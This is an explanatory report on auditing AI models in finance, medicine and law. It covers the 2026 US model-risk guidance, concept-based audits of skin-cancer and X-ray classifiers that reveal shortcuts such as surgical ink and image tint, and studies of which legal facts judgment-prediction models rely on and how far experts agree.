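On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. The new text sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

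The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge but words it differently. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But the agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick contrasts this with the old guidance, which discussed separate reporting lines, pay, and explicit authority to challenge developers in detail. The change may matter little at a bank with a strong review culture, but at a bank with a weaker one, a validator who reports to the head of development now has less official text to cite.

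How much a bank checks a model now depends on the model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on its output) with its purpose. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity and the number of assumptions. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for changes. The agencies name no tiers and let each bank decide how to group its models, though consultants talk of "model tiering".

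A hospital could use the same idea to decide which of its models deserve a concept audit. A melanoma classifier that screens thousands of patients a year would rank far above a tool that predicts missed appointments. But the hospital would need a broader definition of harm than the 2026 text, which refers to "adverse financial consequences" where the 2011 letter referred to "adverse consequences". A false alarm about a mole may cost the hospital nothing, or even bring in revenue from the biopsy, while the patient undergoes unnecessary surgery.

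Under both versions, banks should also look at risk across models, because several can fail together if they share data or assumptions. This reasoning applies well to medical and legal products that different companies build on the same language model. If one product wrongly relies on a concept, that concept is worth testing in the others.

### The gap for generative AI

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions with some autonomy, because the agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance applies to other AI models, so it covers a bank's equivalent of the melanoma classifier but not the equivalent of a language model that answers questions about patient files or drafts legal memos. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many of the concerns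 about AI themselves.

The OCC wrote in its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies had probably not issued it by early December. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists the agencies' joint proposal on outside suppliers but no such request.

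On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for bank examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Examiners are to focus less on a system's technical sophistication than on what could happen if it fails, how much it can do alone and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Higher stakes may justify "more independent validation". But the framework sets no enforceable standards, and under it the older model-risk principles are merely "instructive", as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

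### Explanations and closed models

The April guidance mentions interpretability once. When evaluating the theory behind a model isn't practical, validators may find "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models more useful. A concept audit would qualify, but so would a chart ranking a credit model's inputs by importance. According to Morrison Foerster, explainability is one of several factors a bank may weigh under the November framework when it classifies a system's risk. An opaque system may therefore get closer supervision without anyone having to explain how it works.

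Many banks buy models whose internals they can't inspect. Under SR 11-7, validation applied equally to models a bank bought and models it built. The Federal Reserve now accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, but says the principles still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, then monitor its results. It can also add an "overlay", an adjustment to the model's output. A clinic's equivalent might be a rule that staff ignore the melanoma score whenever ink is visible.

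Model-risk guidance does not give a bank the right to see a model's activations. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the agencies' proposal on outside suppliers as principles-based and non-binding, so the proposal seems unlikely to create that right. Comments are open until 16 December 2026. For now, a buyer who wants to test concepts inside a closed model has to negotiate access in the contract, and a large bank has much more bargaining power than a rural hospital or a county court.

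### Who does these jobs in hospitals and courts

The nearest American counterpart for hospitals is voluntary guidance on responsible use of AI, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition brings together health systems and technology companies. The two organisations advise hospitals to set up a governance structure, ask vendors how they tested for accuracy and bias, monitor tools in use and report safety incidents confidentially. They said playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. The guidance gives the hospital, as owner, many duties, but it doesn't establish an independent validator who can demand access to a vendor's model, and it leaves the choice of concepts open.

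Many hospitals do little checking of their own. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61% of those that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. A regulator may have reviewed a product before sale, but only using the maker's evidence, which may reveal little about how it performs with one hospital's patients and cameras.

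In July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts circulated interim guidance that advises users to verify AI output independently and encourages courts to write their own policies. This leaves the checking to the judge or clerk who uses the tool. The American Bar Association's opinion puts law firms in the same position. A lawyer who checks each memo is both user and validator, a combination that SR 11-7 was designed to avoid.

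Some states have partly filled the gap for tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend before trial. A 2019 California law requires agencies to validate the tools they use at least every three years, including for bias by race and gender. An Idaho law from the same year stops builders from using trade secrecy to withhold the records behind a tool from a defendant. Most of these tools are simple scoring sheets, so auditing them doesn't require reading activations, but the two laws show that a legislature can require validation and access.

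| Role | Bank | Hospital that buys a model | Court that licenses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The bank's modelling team or a vendor | A vendor, often building on another company's model | A vendor |
| Validator | Independent staff or an outside firm | A data science team at some hospitals; otherwise nobody | Usually nobody, apart from validation studies of some pretrial tools |
| Owner | Senior management and the board | Hospital executives, often through an AI committee | The court's administration or another public agency |
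| User | Loan officers, traders, risk managers | Clinicians | Judges, clerks, probation officers |
| Who bears most of the harm from an error | The bank, and sometimes its customers | Patients | Defendants and litigants |

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Banks can compare a model's predictions with what later happened, an advantage that most hospitals and courts lack. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year. The bank expects 200 defaults and observes 320. If loans defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so a gap of 120 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the gap weaker evidence against the model, but the bank would still know within a year that it had a discrepancy to investigate, even if no validator had thought of the cause. Outcomes analysis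 can therefore partly make up for a bad list of concepts.

A melanoma classifier gets only some of this feedback. If it flags a mole and a surgeon removes it, a pathologist can report whether it was cancer. Enough false alarms might have led someone to the ink. But surgeons don't usually remove moles that look harmless, so a missed melanoma may come to light years later in another clinic, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the original score. Banks have a similar problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

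Court decisions are even harder to check against outcomes. A defendant detained before trial has little opportunity to reoffend, so the prediction goes untested. For released defendants, the usual measure is a new arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. No later event proves a sentence or a legal argument correct. An appeal can overturn a judgment, but most judgments are never appealed, and appeal judges may disagree.

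A hospital or court can copy the separation of roles, the tests of effective challenge and the ranking by materiality with little change. It can't count on outcomes to expose a concept that the list left out, so the choice of concepts matters more there than in a bank. Even good outcome data can't show whether a model should use a concept. A back-test might have supported the *Loomis* court's decision to accept sex as a factor, but it couldn't have shown whether the factor was improper, as the defendant argued.

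## Candidate concepts from clinicians

Clinicians have already written down many of the features they use to reach a diagnosis, so an auditor can start a concept list by copying them. The 7-point checklist is a typical source. Dermatologists use it with a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the surface of the skin. It covers seven of them:

- **Pigment network:** a grid of brown lines around paler areas. An even, symmetrical grid suggests a harmless mole, and lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing suggest melanoma.
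- **Blue-whitish veil:** an irregular bluish patch under a whitish haze, like ground glass.
- **Vascular structures:** visible blood vessels.
- **Pigmentation:** uneven dark areas.
- **Streaks:** dark lines at the edge of the mole.
- **Dots and globules:** small, round, dark spots.
- **Regression structures:** pale, scar-like or speckled areas where part of the mole has faded.

An auditor needs more than the seven names, because the warning sign is often an atypical version of a structure that harmless moles also have. For pigment networks, the auditor needs example images of atypical ones as well as of networks in general, and software may not be able to supply them. Rahman and colleagues tested a scoring model on images from another centre. It recognised streaks, regression and veil with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92, but its AUC for telling atypical pigment networks from typical ones was only 0.58.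 Dermatologists would probably have to label atypical networks by hand.

Clinical guidelines supply more candidates. The ABCDE rule for melanoma lists asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter and evolution. A classifier given a single photograph can't detect change over time, so an auditor can drop evolution. The classifier can measure diameter only if the photograph includes a scale reference such as a ruler, and the ruler belongs on the list too because it is a possible shortcut.

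For tools that recommend treatment, multidisciplinary meetings, where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and oncologists discuss a patient's care, are a better source of concepts. An auditor taking notes there would hear concepts that diagnostic checklists usually leave out, such as whether the patient is fit enough for an operation.

A checklist could once describe nearly everything a medical imaging system used. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the ImageChecker, which the FDA approved in 1998 to help radiologists read mammograms. Its developers programmed it to look for two patterns: clusters of at least three bright spots, and lines radiating from a common point. Other developers programmed skin cancer systems to follow the 7-point checklist. A neural network learns its own patterns from the training images, so an auditor can now treat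 a checklist only as a set of guesses about what the network uses.

### Reviewing a model's errors

Clinicians can also find candidate concepts by examining a model's mistakes. This is easier when the mistakes have already been sorted into groups, and a tool called MONET can help with the sorting. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford trained MONET on more than 100,000 skin images paired with text from medical articles and textbooks. Training turns each image and each text into a list of numbers and makes the lists for matching pairs more similar. To score a new photograph for "ulcer", MONET measures how similar the photograph's list is to the word's. Its scores were about as accurate as those of models trained on images that experts had labelled, so it could spare auditors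 much of the labelling.

The MONET team trained a melanoma and skin cancer classifier on images from Vienna and tested it on images from Barcelona, where its AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.707. They grouped similar-looking test images and identified the groups with the most errors. For each of these, they used MONET to list the concepts that distinguished it from a similar group that the classifier handled well. Several lists included redness. In one reddish group, the classifier had classified 55 of 74 cancers as benign. Redness was associated with benign lesions in the Vienna images but with cancer in the Barcelona images.

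MONET scores only the concepts someone types in. The team could find purple ink and orange stickers in a collection of over 70,000 images because they had added both to a list of 48 clinical terms. Most of the lesions with orange stickers were benign. Chanwoo Kim, the lead author, told the Allen School that dermatologists often used the stickers on children, who tend to have benign lesions. A classifier trained on these images could learn that a sticker means a benign lesion, which would be dangerous for an adult with a sticker.

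### What dermatologists saw in five classifiers

The most detailed evidence on what clinicians add comes from an audit that started without a list of concepts. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five skin cancer classifiers. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were phone apps for the public. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a famous academic model, and ModelDerm was an academic model whose later version was approved in Europe. The fifth was a smaller copy of a competition winner. The developers of other prominent systems declined to share their models.

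The researchers trained two image generators for each classifier, one on dermoscopic images and one on ordinary photographs. Given an image x and a target score c, a generator G had to meet three conditions:

1. G(x, c) looks like a real image.
2. The classifier f gives it roughly the target score: f(G(x, c)) ≈ c.
3. Changing the image back recovers the original: G(G(x, c), c₀) ≈ x, where c₀ is the original score.

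The third condition stops the generator from drawing a different mole. From each original, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers also adjusted the training so that the generator would change only features that affected the classifier's score. A difference between the two versions therefore suggested what the classifier relied on.

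Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, compared the versions without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they noticed. After each had seen 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. The study used 192 original images, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, each dermatologist would need 24 hours to review them. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

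Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most image pairs. The classifiers generally treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it was not trained on. Three of the classifiers also used atypical pigment networks, and some used the blue-whitish veil.

The 7-point checklist covers these cues, at least roughly, but the dermatologists also noted many differences outside the lesion. In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin, which was associated with a malignant prediction. More prominent skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict "benign". Brown spots on the surrounding skin made a melanoma prediction more or less likely, depending on the classifier. For the competition model, the dermatologists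 noted in 42% of dermoscopic pairs that the background differed in how pink it was. The researchers found no dermatological literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use these background features as signs.

Tint is easy to change by itself, so the researchers tested that finding by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could have a similar effect in a clinic.

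Most of the other cues had no such check, because the researchers couldn't reliably change them one at a time. They also couldn't tell whether the darker background meant darker skin or dimmer light. How often a cue appears in the notes doesn't measure how strongly a classifier relies on it, since a change that is hard to see may move the score a lot.

The study didn't compare the dermatologists with engineers, so it can't show how much engineers would have missed. An engineer might well have noticed the pink tint, but recognising an atypical pigment network takes training, as does knowing that skin grooves can reveal a patient's age or the body part pictured. Clinicians can also suggest how a cue got into the data. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the audit, suggests that a classifier might link hair with melanoma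 because many melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin.

The dermatologists named these cues while comparing two versions of the same picture. If someone had asked them beforehand what a melanoma classifier might rely on, they would probably have started with the checklist and might never have mentioned skin grooves. An auditor should therefore ask clinicians twice, once before they see anything from the model and again while they look at altered images or grouped errors.

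### Cues that clinicians can see but may not explain

A clinician may recognise a cue without knowing why it helps the model. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google separated identifying a cue from explaining its usefulness. They studied eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. Using an image generator with a separate control for each of many visual attributes, they turned each attribute up and down and kept those that most often changed a classifier's prediction. An ophthalmologist or a radiologist then said what each attribute seemed to be, and a panel that also included engineers and social scientists discussed why it might be useful to the classifier.

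One classifier's predictions of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the eye were linked to eye makeup. An ophthalmologist can easily see makeup, but its connection with haemoglobin is social as well as medical. Women wear more eye makeup than men and have lower haemoglobin on average, which probably explains the link. On chest X-rays, underexposure was linked to a prediction of "abnormal". Lang and colleagues argue that technical or clinical experts working alone would be unlikely to find associations like these. That is plausible, but they are judging their own panel, and they present its explanations as hypotheses for further study.

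Exposure, colour balance and stickers are missing from diagnostic vocabulary because they are not signs of disease. Nurses, radiographers and photographers know about them because they handle the patient and the camera, so an auditor should ask them what happens between the first suspicion of disease and the saved image. DeGrave recounts two cases where this might have helped. Classifiers for collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A pneumonia classifier identified which hospital an X-ray came from by its left and right markers.

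### Race in X-rays

Race is a harder case, because clinicians may be unable to see it in a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, reaching AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. They report that radiologists widely believe identifying race from a scan is almost impossible, but this belief is weaker evidence than scores on a reading test would be.

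The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached about 0.65. Removing bone density information from X-rays made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks even kept their accuracy on images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable.

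The result doesn't hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were much less accurate for race and didn't transfer well between institutions. Their race predictions seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. An auditor therefore has to test for race separately in each kind of scan.

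Clinicians can still put "race" on a concept list, but they can't pick out example images by eye, so the labels have to come from patients' records. A radiologist who believes that race has nothing to do with reading X-rays may see no reason to list it. Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can detect race from scans, but an audit would have to test whether diagnostic models rely on it.

| Cue | On a diagnostic checklist? | How researchers found it | Who could probably explain it |
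|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | Yes | Dermatologists compared altered images | Dermatologists |
| Surgical ink | No | They photographed moles with and without it | Surgeons |
| Orange stickers | No | They scored a large image collection with MONET | Staff who photograph children's skin |
| Pink tint | No | Dermatologists compared altered images | Whoever sets up the cameras and lights |
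| Eye makeup | No | A mixed panel studied altered images | Social scientists and clinicians together |
| Race in X-rays | No | They trained networks on self-reported race | Nobody so far |

### Which clinicians to ask

Like the participants in the MHRA's workshop, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar argue in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that different groups need different explanations. They treat clinicians as one group, but needs also differ between specialties. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, can in principle point a radiologist to a mass in the lung. It is less useful to a dermatologist, because several features of a mole can overlap in the same spot.

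The expert on a disease may also not be the person who uses the tool. A dermatologist can propose the blue-whitish veil as a concept, but a family doctor or nurse who uses the classifier knows how the clinic lights its photographs. The two phone apps in the dermatology audit were for people with no medical training. All five classifiers performed poorly on a set of images with diverse skin tones and uncommon conditions, and a dermatologist who mostly treats pale skin may not think of the concepts that matter for other patients.

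Clinicians can disagree about whether a model should use a cue at all. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but no established diagnostic guideline includes them. A pink rim around a mole can accompany melanoma or an irritated benign growth. The auditor should record such disagreements next to the concept, since readers who learn that the model relies on brown spots may otherwise disagree about whether this is a fault or good practice.

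### Whether to keep to clinicians' concepts

Some researchers want clinicians' concepts built into the model itself. When two doctors disagree about a scan, one can say that the edge of a mass is irregular, and the other can look and reply. A doctor can dispute a model's output this way only if it comes with reasons in the same terms, as it does in concept bottleneck models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that a clinician can correct a concept the model got wrong, and the diagnosis changes accordingly. Someone must usually label the training images with every concept.

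Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, reduced that effort by using software to search written reports for phrases that radiologists had chosen. Their model, trained and tested on 35,893 X-rays with reports, classified lung conditions more accurately than both a standard network and a bottleneck model that had learned its concepts without expert help. Of the concepts it proposed, 77% matched the radiologists' reports, compared with 59% for the model without expert help. But the comparison counted only the phrases that radiologists had chosen, which favoured the model trained on them. The clinical check was also small, with one radiologist rating explanations for 60 X-rays.

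Concepts chosen by clinicians can leave out useful information. The MONET team built bottleneck models with all 48 clinical terms and again with 11 that dermatologists had selected for melanoma. With the shorter list, the AUC for melanoma fell only from 0.896 to 0.892, but the AUC for skin cancer in general, which has no guideline comparable to melanoma's, fell from 0.854 to 0.805. Agreement with clinicians doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Of the classifiers audited by DeGrave and colleagues, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which images looked malignant, but others were better at predicting which lesions were malignant.

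Networks can also predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. Lang and colleagues found differences between men's and women's retinas that were previously unknown and seem physiologically plausible. Auditors who treated every unfamiliar cue as an error would have counted these differences as faults.

There is therefore a strong case for using shared concepts in the explanations that doctors see, since doctors may have to defend a decision to colleagues within minutes. But these concepts are a poor limit on what an audit looks for, because no one would mention a pink tint or an orange sticker when debating a diagnosis. Even an open search depends on what people can notice. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists enter any difference they could describe, but acknowledge that the dermatologists may still have missed patterns peculiar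 to the models.

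## Candidate concepts from lawyers

Lawyers can name facts that should affect the outcome of a case, such as a signed nondisclosure agreement, and properties that must not affect it, such as a party's race. An audit needs both, because a legal model that ignores a relevant fact gives bad advice, and one that responds to an improper property may treat people unequally. But lawyers often disagree about which group a fact belongs in, and arguing about that is a large part of their job.

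### Facts that should matter

The most convenient ready-made list comes from American trade-secret law, where a company sues someone for taking or using its confidential information. CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching students to argue from earlier cases, sorts such disputes by 26 "factors". Each factor is a typical fact pattern that legal experts drew from past cases, and each favours one side. Thirteen help the plaintiff and thirteen help the defendant. Many come in rough pairs:

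| Issue | Helps the plaintiff | Helps the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Security | It took concrete security measures | It took none |
| Disclosure to outsiders | It imposed confidentiality restrictions | It disclosed product information |
| Agreements | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | The agreement didn't specify what was confidential |
| How the defendant got the information | By deception | By reverse engineering |

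No factor decides a case alone. A plaintiff who guarded a secret well can still lose if the defendant worked it out by taking the product apart. But because each factor is known to favour one side, an auditor can test whether a model's estimate moves in the right direction, as well as how far it moves. If adding a nondisclosure agreement to the facts lowers the model's estimate of the plaintiff's chances, something is probably wrong.

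Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 factors inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. Their corpus had 6,992 short passages that expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. In the human check of 220 passages, 217 labels matched the language models' labels.

Besides training probes on the full activations, the researchers tested how well a single sparse autoencoder feature could detect each factor. They picked the feature that best separated passages with and without the factor, then scored it on new passages. At the best of the three layers tested, these features reached AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00. Five chosen features from the middle layer averaged about 0.99, while five random ones averaged between 0.53 and 0.58. An auditor could therefore track a factor with a few feature values instead of thousands of activation values.

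However, like the probes, the features may respond only to stock phrases, since simple word counts also separated the passages almost perfectly. Three of the four examples that Zhang and Ashley print for "no security measures" mention a shared drive with no access controls. The features can also fail to separate legally distinct facts. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". A court might treat the possibility of reverse engineering as evidence that the information was never much of a secret, and actual reverse engineering as evidence of how the defendant obtained it.

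Zhang and Ashley showed that the factors are readable, but not that the models rely on them, because they didn't suppress or amplify any feature to see whether the models' answers changed. They suggest testing passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. A lawyer would be well placed to write these passages, because the hard part is knowing which small changes matter legally.

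### Signals that should not matter

Obvious candidates for the improper group include protected traits such as race, a party's name, and the status of whoever makes an argument. An auditor can test the effect of status by attributing the same argument to someone else. Other improper signals are incidental features of how courts write documents, and even an experienced lawyer might not think of them without seeing what a model has learned.

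T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found several candidate concepts. The court hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers trained networks to predict from the court's summary of the facts whether it had found a violation. Court staff finalise that summary only after the decision, so the text can contain clues to the outcome.

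To find such traces, the researchers trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from individual words. They removed the words the trees used, trained new trees on the remaining words, and repeated the process. Oana Ichim, a legal scholar who had worked at the court, then sorted the removed words into legally genuine and spurious ones.

One spurious word, "represented", appeared in 68% of the training cases labelled "no violation" and only 17% of those with a violation. Most of the "no violation" cases were complaints that the court had rejected on procedural grounds without judging their merits. The summaries of these complaints nearly always open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. When the researchers inserted "represented" into a case with a violation, the trained networks changed their prediction.

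Paragraph numbers were an even stronger cue, because they start lower in the rejected cases. When the researchers deleted them from the test cases, one network's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 81 to 51 out of 100.

The researchers then trained the networks not to use the spurious words, the length of the text or the identity of the accused state. They attached a second classifier for each signal, which tried to read the signal from the main network's activations. With one signal, the main network learned to minimise

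L(outcome) − λ · L(signal)

where L(outcome) is its own error in predicting the judgment, L(signal) is the second classifier's error, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The second classifier meanwhile tried to reduce its error. The main network therefore had to predict judgments from activations in which the signal was hard to read.

This helped a little. For each case, the researchers identified the paragraphs that most influenced the prediction and compared them with those a legal expert had marked as relevant. When the task was to predict which articles of the Convention a state had violated, the share that matched rose from 40% to 46%, compared with 37% for paragraphs chosen at random. Accuracy barely changed. The expert had still not marked more than half of the most influential paragraphs, either because the networks relied on other shortcuts or because the expert's marks did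 not capture everything that matters.

Experts could also dispute how the words were sorted. Ichim counted a word as genuine only if it could enter legal reasoning by itself. "Religious" was spurious by that rule, because a case about religion can fall under several articles and depends on criteria such as tolerance and pluralism. The spurious lists also include "detained" and "investigation". Another human rights lawyer could object that Article 5 is largely about detention, and that a delayed investigation can itself be a violation. T.Y.S.S and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might divide the words differently.

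*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a country's law fixes one stable set of facts that determine each judgment. In its example, a 47-year-old white European man robs a woman of her car, and his age, race, sex and region make no difference to whether he committed robbery. The assumption is right about guilt, but some of these traits may affect the sentence. The *Loomis* court accepted the use of sex in a risk score, and many legal systems punish young offenders less severely. Chen and colleagues also found that a leading legal model's predictions depended mainly on punctuation and function words such as "the". No lawyer would defend relying on these signals, so an auditor can add them to the list of concepts to audit before lawyers settle the harder questions.

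### Scoring the phrases behind a judgment

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) combined both groups of facts in one score. For each criminal case, senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then voted on whether each phrase was relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden. Most of the forbidden phrases described another person's actions.

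The researchers hid the phrases in every possible combination, 1,024 in all, and recorded how strongly the model favoured its judgment each time. From these scores they calculated the effect of each pattern of phrases. An AND pattern takes effect only when all its phrases are visible. For two phrases A and B, its effect is

v(A and B) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither)

where v is the part of the model's score that the method assigns to AND patterns. The result is what the pair adds beyond the two phrases separately. An OR pattern takes effect when any of its phrases is visible.

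An AND pattern counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR pattern counts in proportion to its relevant phrases, so a pattern with one relevant phrase out of two is half reliable. The final score is

reliable share = total size of reliable effects / total size of all effects

ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose "threw a punch" has an effect of 0.8 and "anger" has an effect of 0.3, and an OR pattern of the two has an effect of 0.2. The reliable share is (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.3, or 69%.

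SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English-language legal texts, was tested on a case in which Andy insulted Bob, the two fought, and Andy punched Bob into a coma. The model answered "assault" mostly because of the punch, but the words "dissatisfaction" and "anger" also raised the score for that answer. The share of reliable effects on the score was 76.9%. It was only 41.5% in another case, in which Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. The phrase "with a shovel" strongly raised the model's score for convicting Andy of assault, although Bob had held the shovel. Across 100 cases from each of five collections, more than half of the effects in the four models tested were unreliable, even though the models often gave the right judgment.

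The share flatters the model, because the paper counts a pattern that joins "anger" to "threw a punch" as fully reliable. In most of the tests, more than 60% of the effects also cancelled each other out, so an unreliable effect may have had little influence on the final answer. A simpler test in the same paper, on a robbery case, is easier to interpret. SaulLM-7B answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's occupation is therefore a good candidate for an audit of any criminal-law model.

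The sixteen voters mostly agreed, and were unanimous on many phrases, but the researchers had deliberately chosen simple, uncontroversial cases and avoided fine differences between countries' laws. Even so, some labels depend on the reader. In one example, Andy stabs Bob "during a conflict" and the model answers "murder". The annotation marks the conflict as irrelevant, but a defence lawyer would probably begin with it because it might support a claim of self-defence or provocation.

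### How far legal experts agree

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement on real cases. Two specialists in European human rights law annotated its data set, RaVE. They were Ichim again and a law professor who had been a trainee at the court. They read the facts of 40 cases and, for each article that the applicant said the state had violated, predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

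The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The average was 0.24, and individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. An average case had 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373. If they had marked words at random, they would have had about 65 in common. A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to roughly 150.

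Word-by-word comparison is strict, since two experts can choose the same event but highlight different amounts of text. Part of the disagreement came from the task itself. Agreement averaged 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's own database, compared with 0.28 for the others. The experts said they needed to know whether an allegation was the main one or a secondary one. Agreement was also low for Article 6, on fair trials, which has many parts that the task didn't distinguish. A concept such as "unfair trial" is therefore too broad for an audit, and lawyers would probably agree more about a specific one such as "the applicant had no interpreter".

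Xu and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that the experts agreed more about which words were relevant when they predicted different outcomes, though the paper is inconsistent about how it coded this comparison. If the finding is right, lawyers can agree on which facts matter while disagreeing about which side those facts help.

The models agreed with the experts even less than the experts agreed with each other, with average kappas of about 0.09 to 0.12. Models that were also given the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better but matched the experts no more closely. An auditor who compares a model with a single lawyer can't tell how much of the mismatch is due to the model.

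In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (January 2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal had one expert judge passages chosen by another expert and by two algorithms. Expert A read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five on fair trials and five on private and family life, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. The algorithms, MaRC and ISR, picked out the text that most influenced a classifier's prediction in the same cases. Expert B then saw only the 30 sets of selected passages and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

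ISR's selections failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as ". f . sold the". MaRC scored best of all the methods on the standard automatic measures of whether a selection reflects what drives the classifier, so text can influence a model's output and still be meaningless to a lawyer. Expert A's passages were longer and kept the events in order, and Namazov and colleagues describe them as far more sufficient.

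This result is compatible with RaVE's because Expert B judged Expert A's choices but never made an independent selection, and a lawyer can accept a colleague's reasons while preferring others. Four legal experts needed several rounds of labelling twelve pilot decisions to agree on guidelines for judging the passages, including a definition of when a passage "supports" a conclusion. The researchers also tried three language models as substitutes for Expert B. The models' judgments matched the expert's only weakly, but these were open models from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

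### Which lawyer to ask

Every legal concept on a list needs to be labelled with a jurisdiction and a date. Doctors can often settle a disagreement about a mole with a biopsy, but only a court can rule on whether a fact is legally relevant, and its ruling applies in one jurisdiction and may not last. CATO's factors, for example, describe American trade-secret law, so an auditor would have to ask a German lawyer which ones apply before using them for a German dispute.

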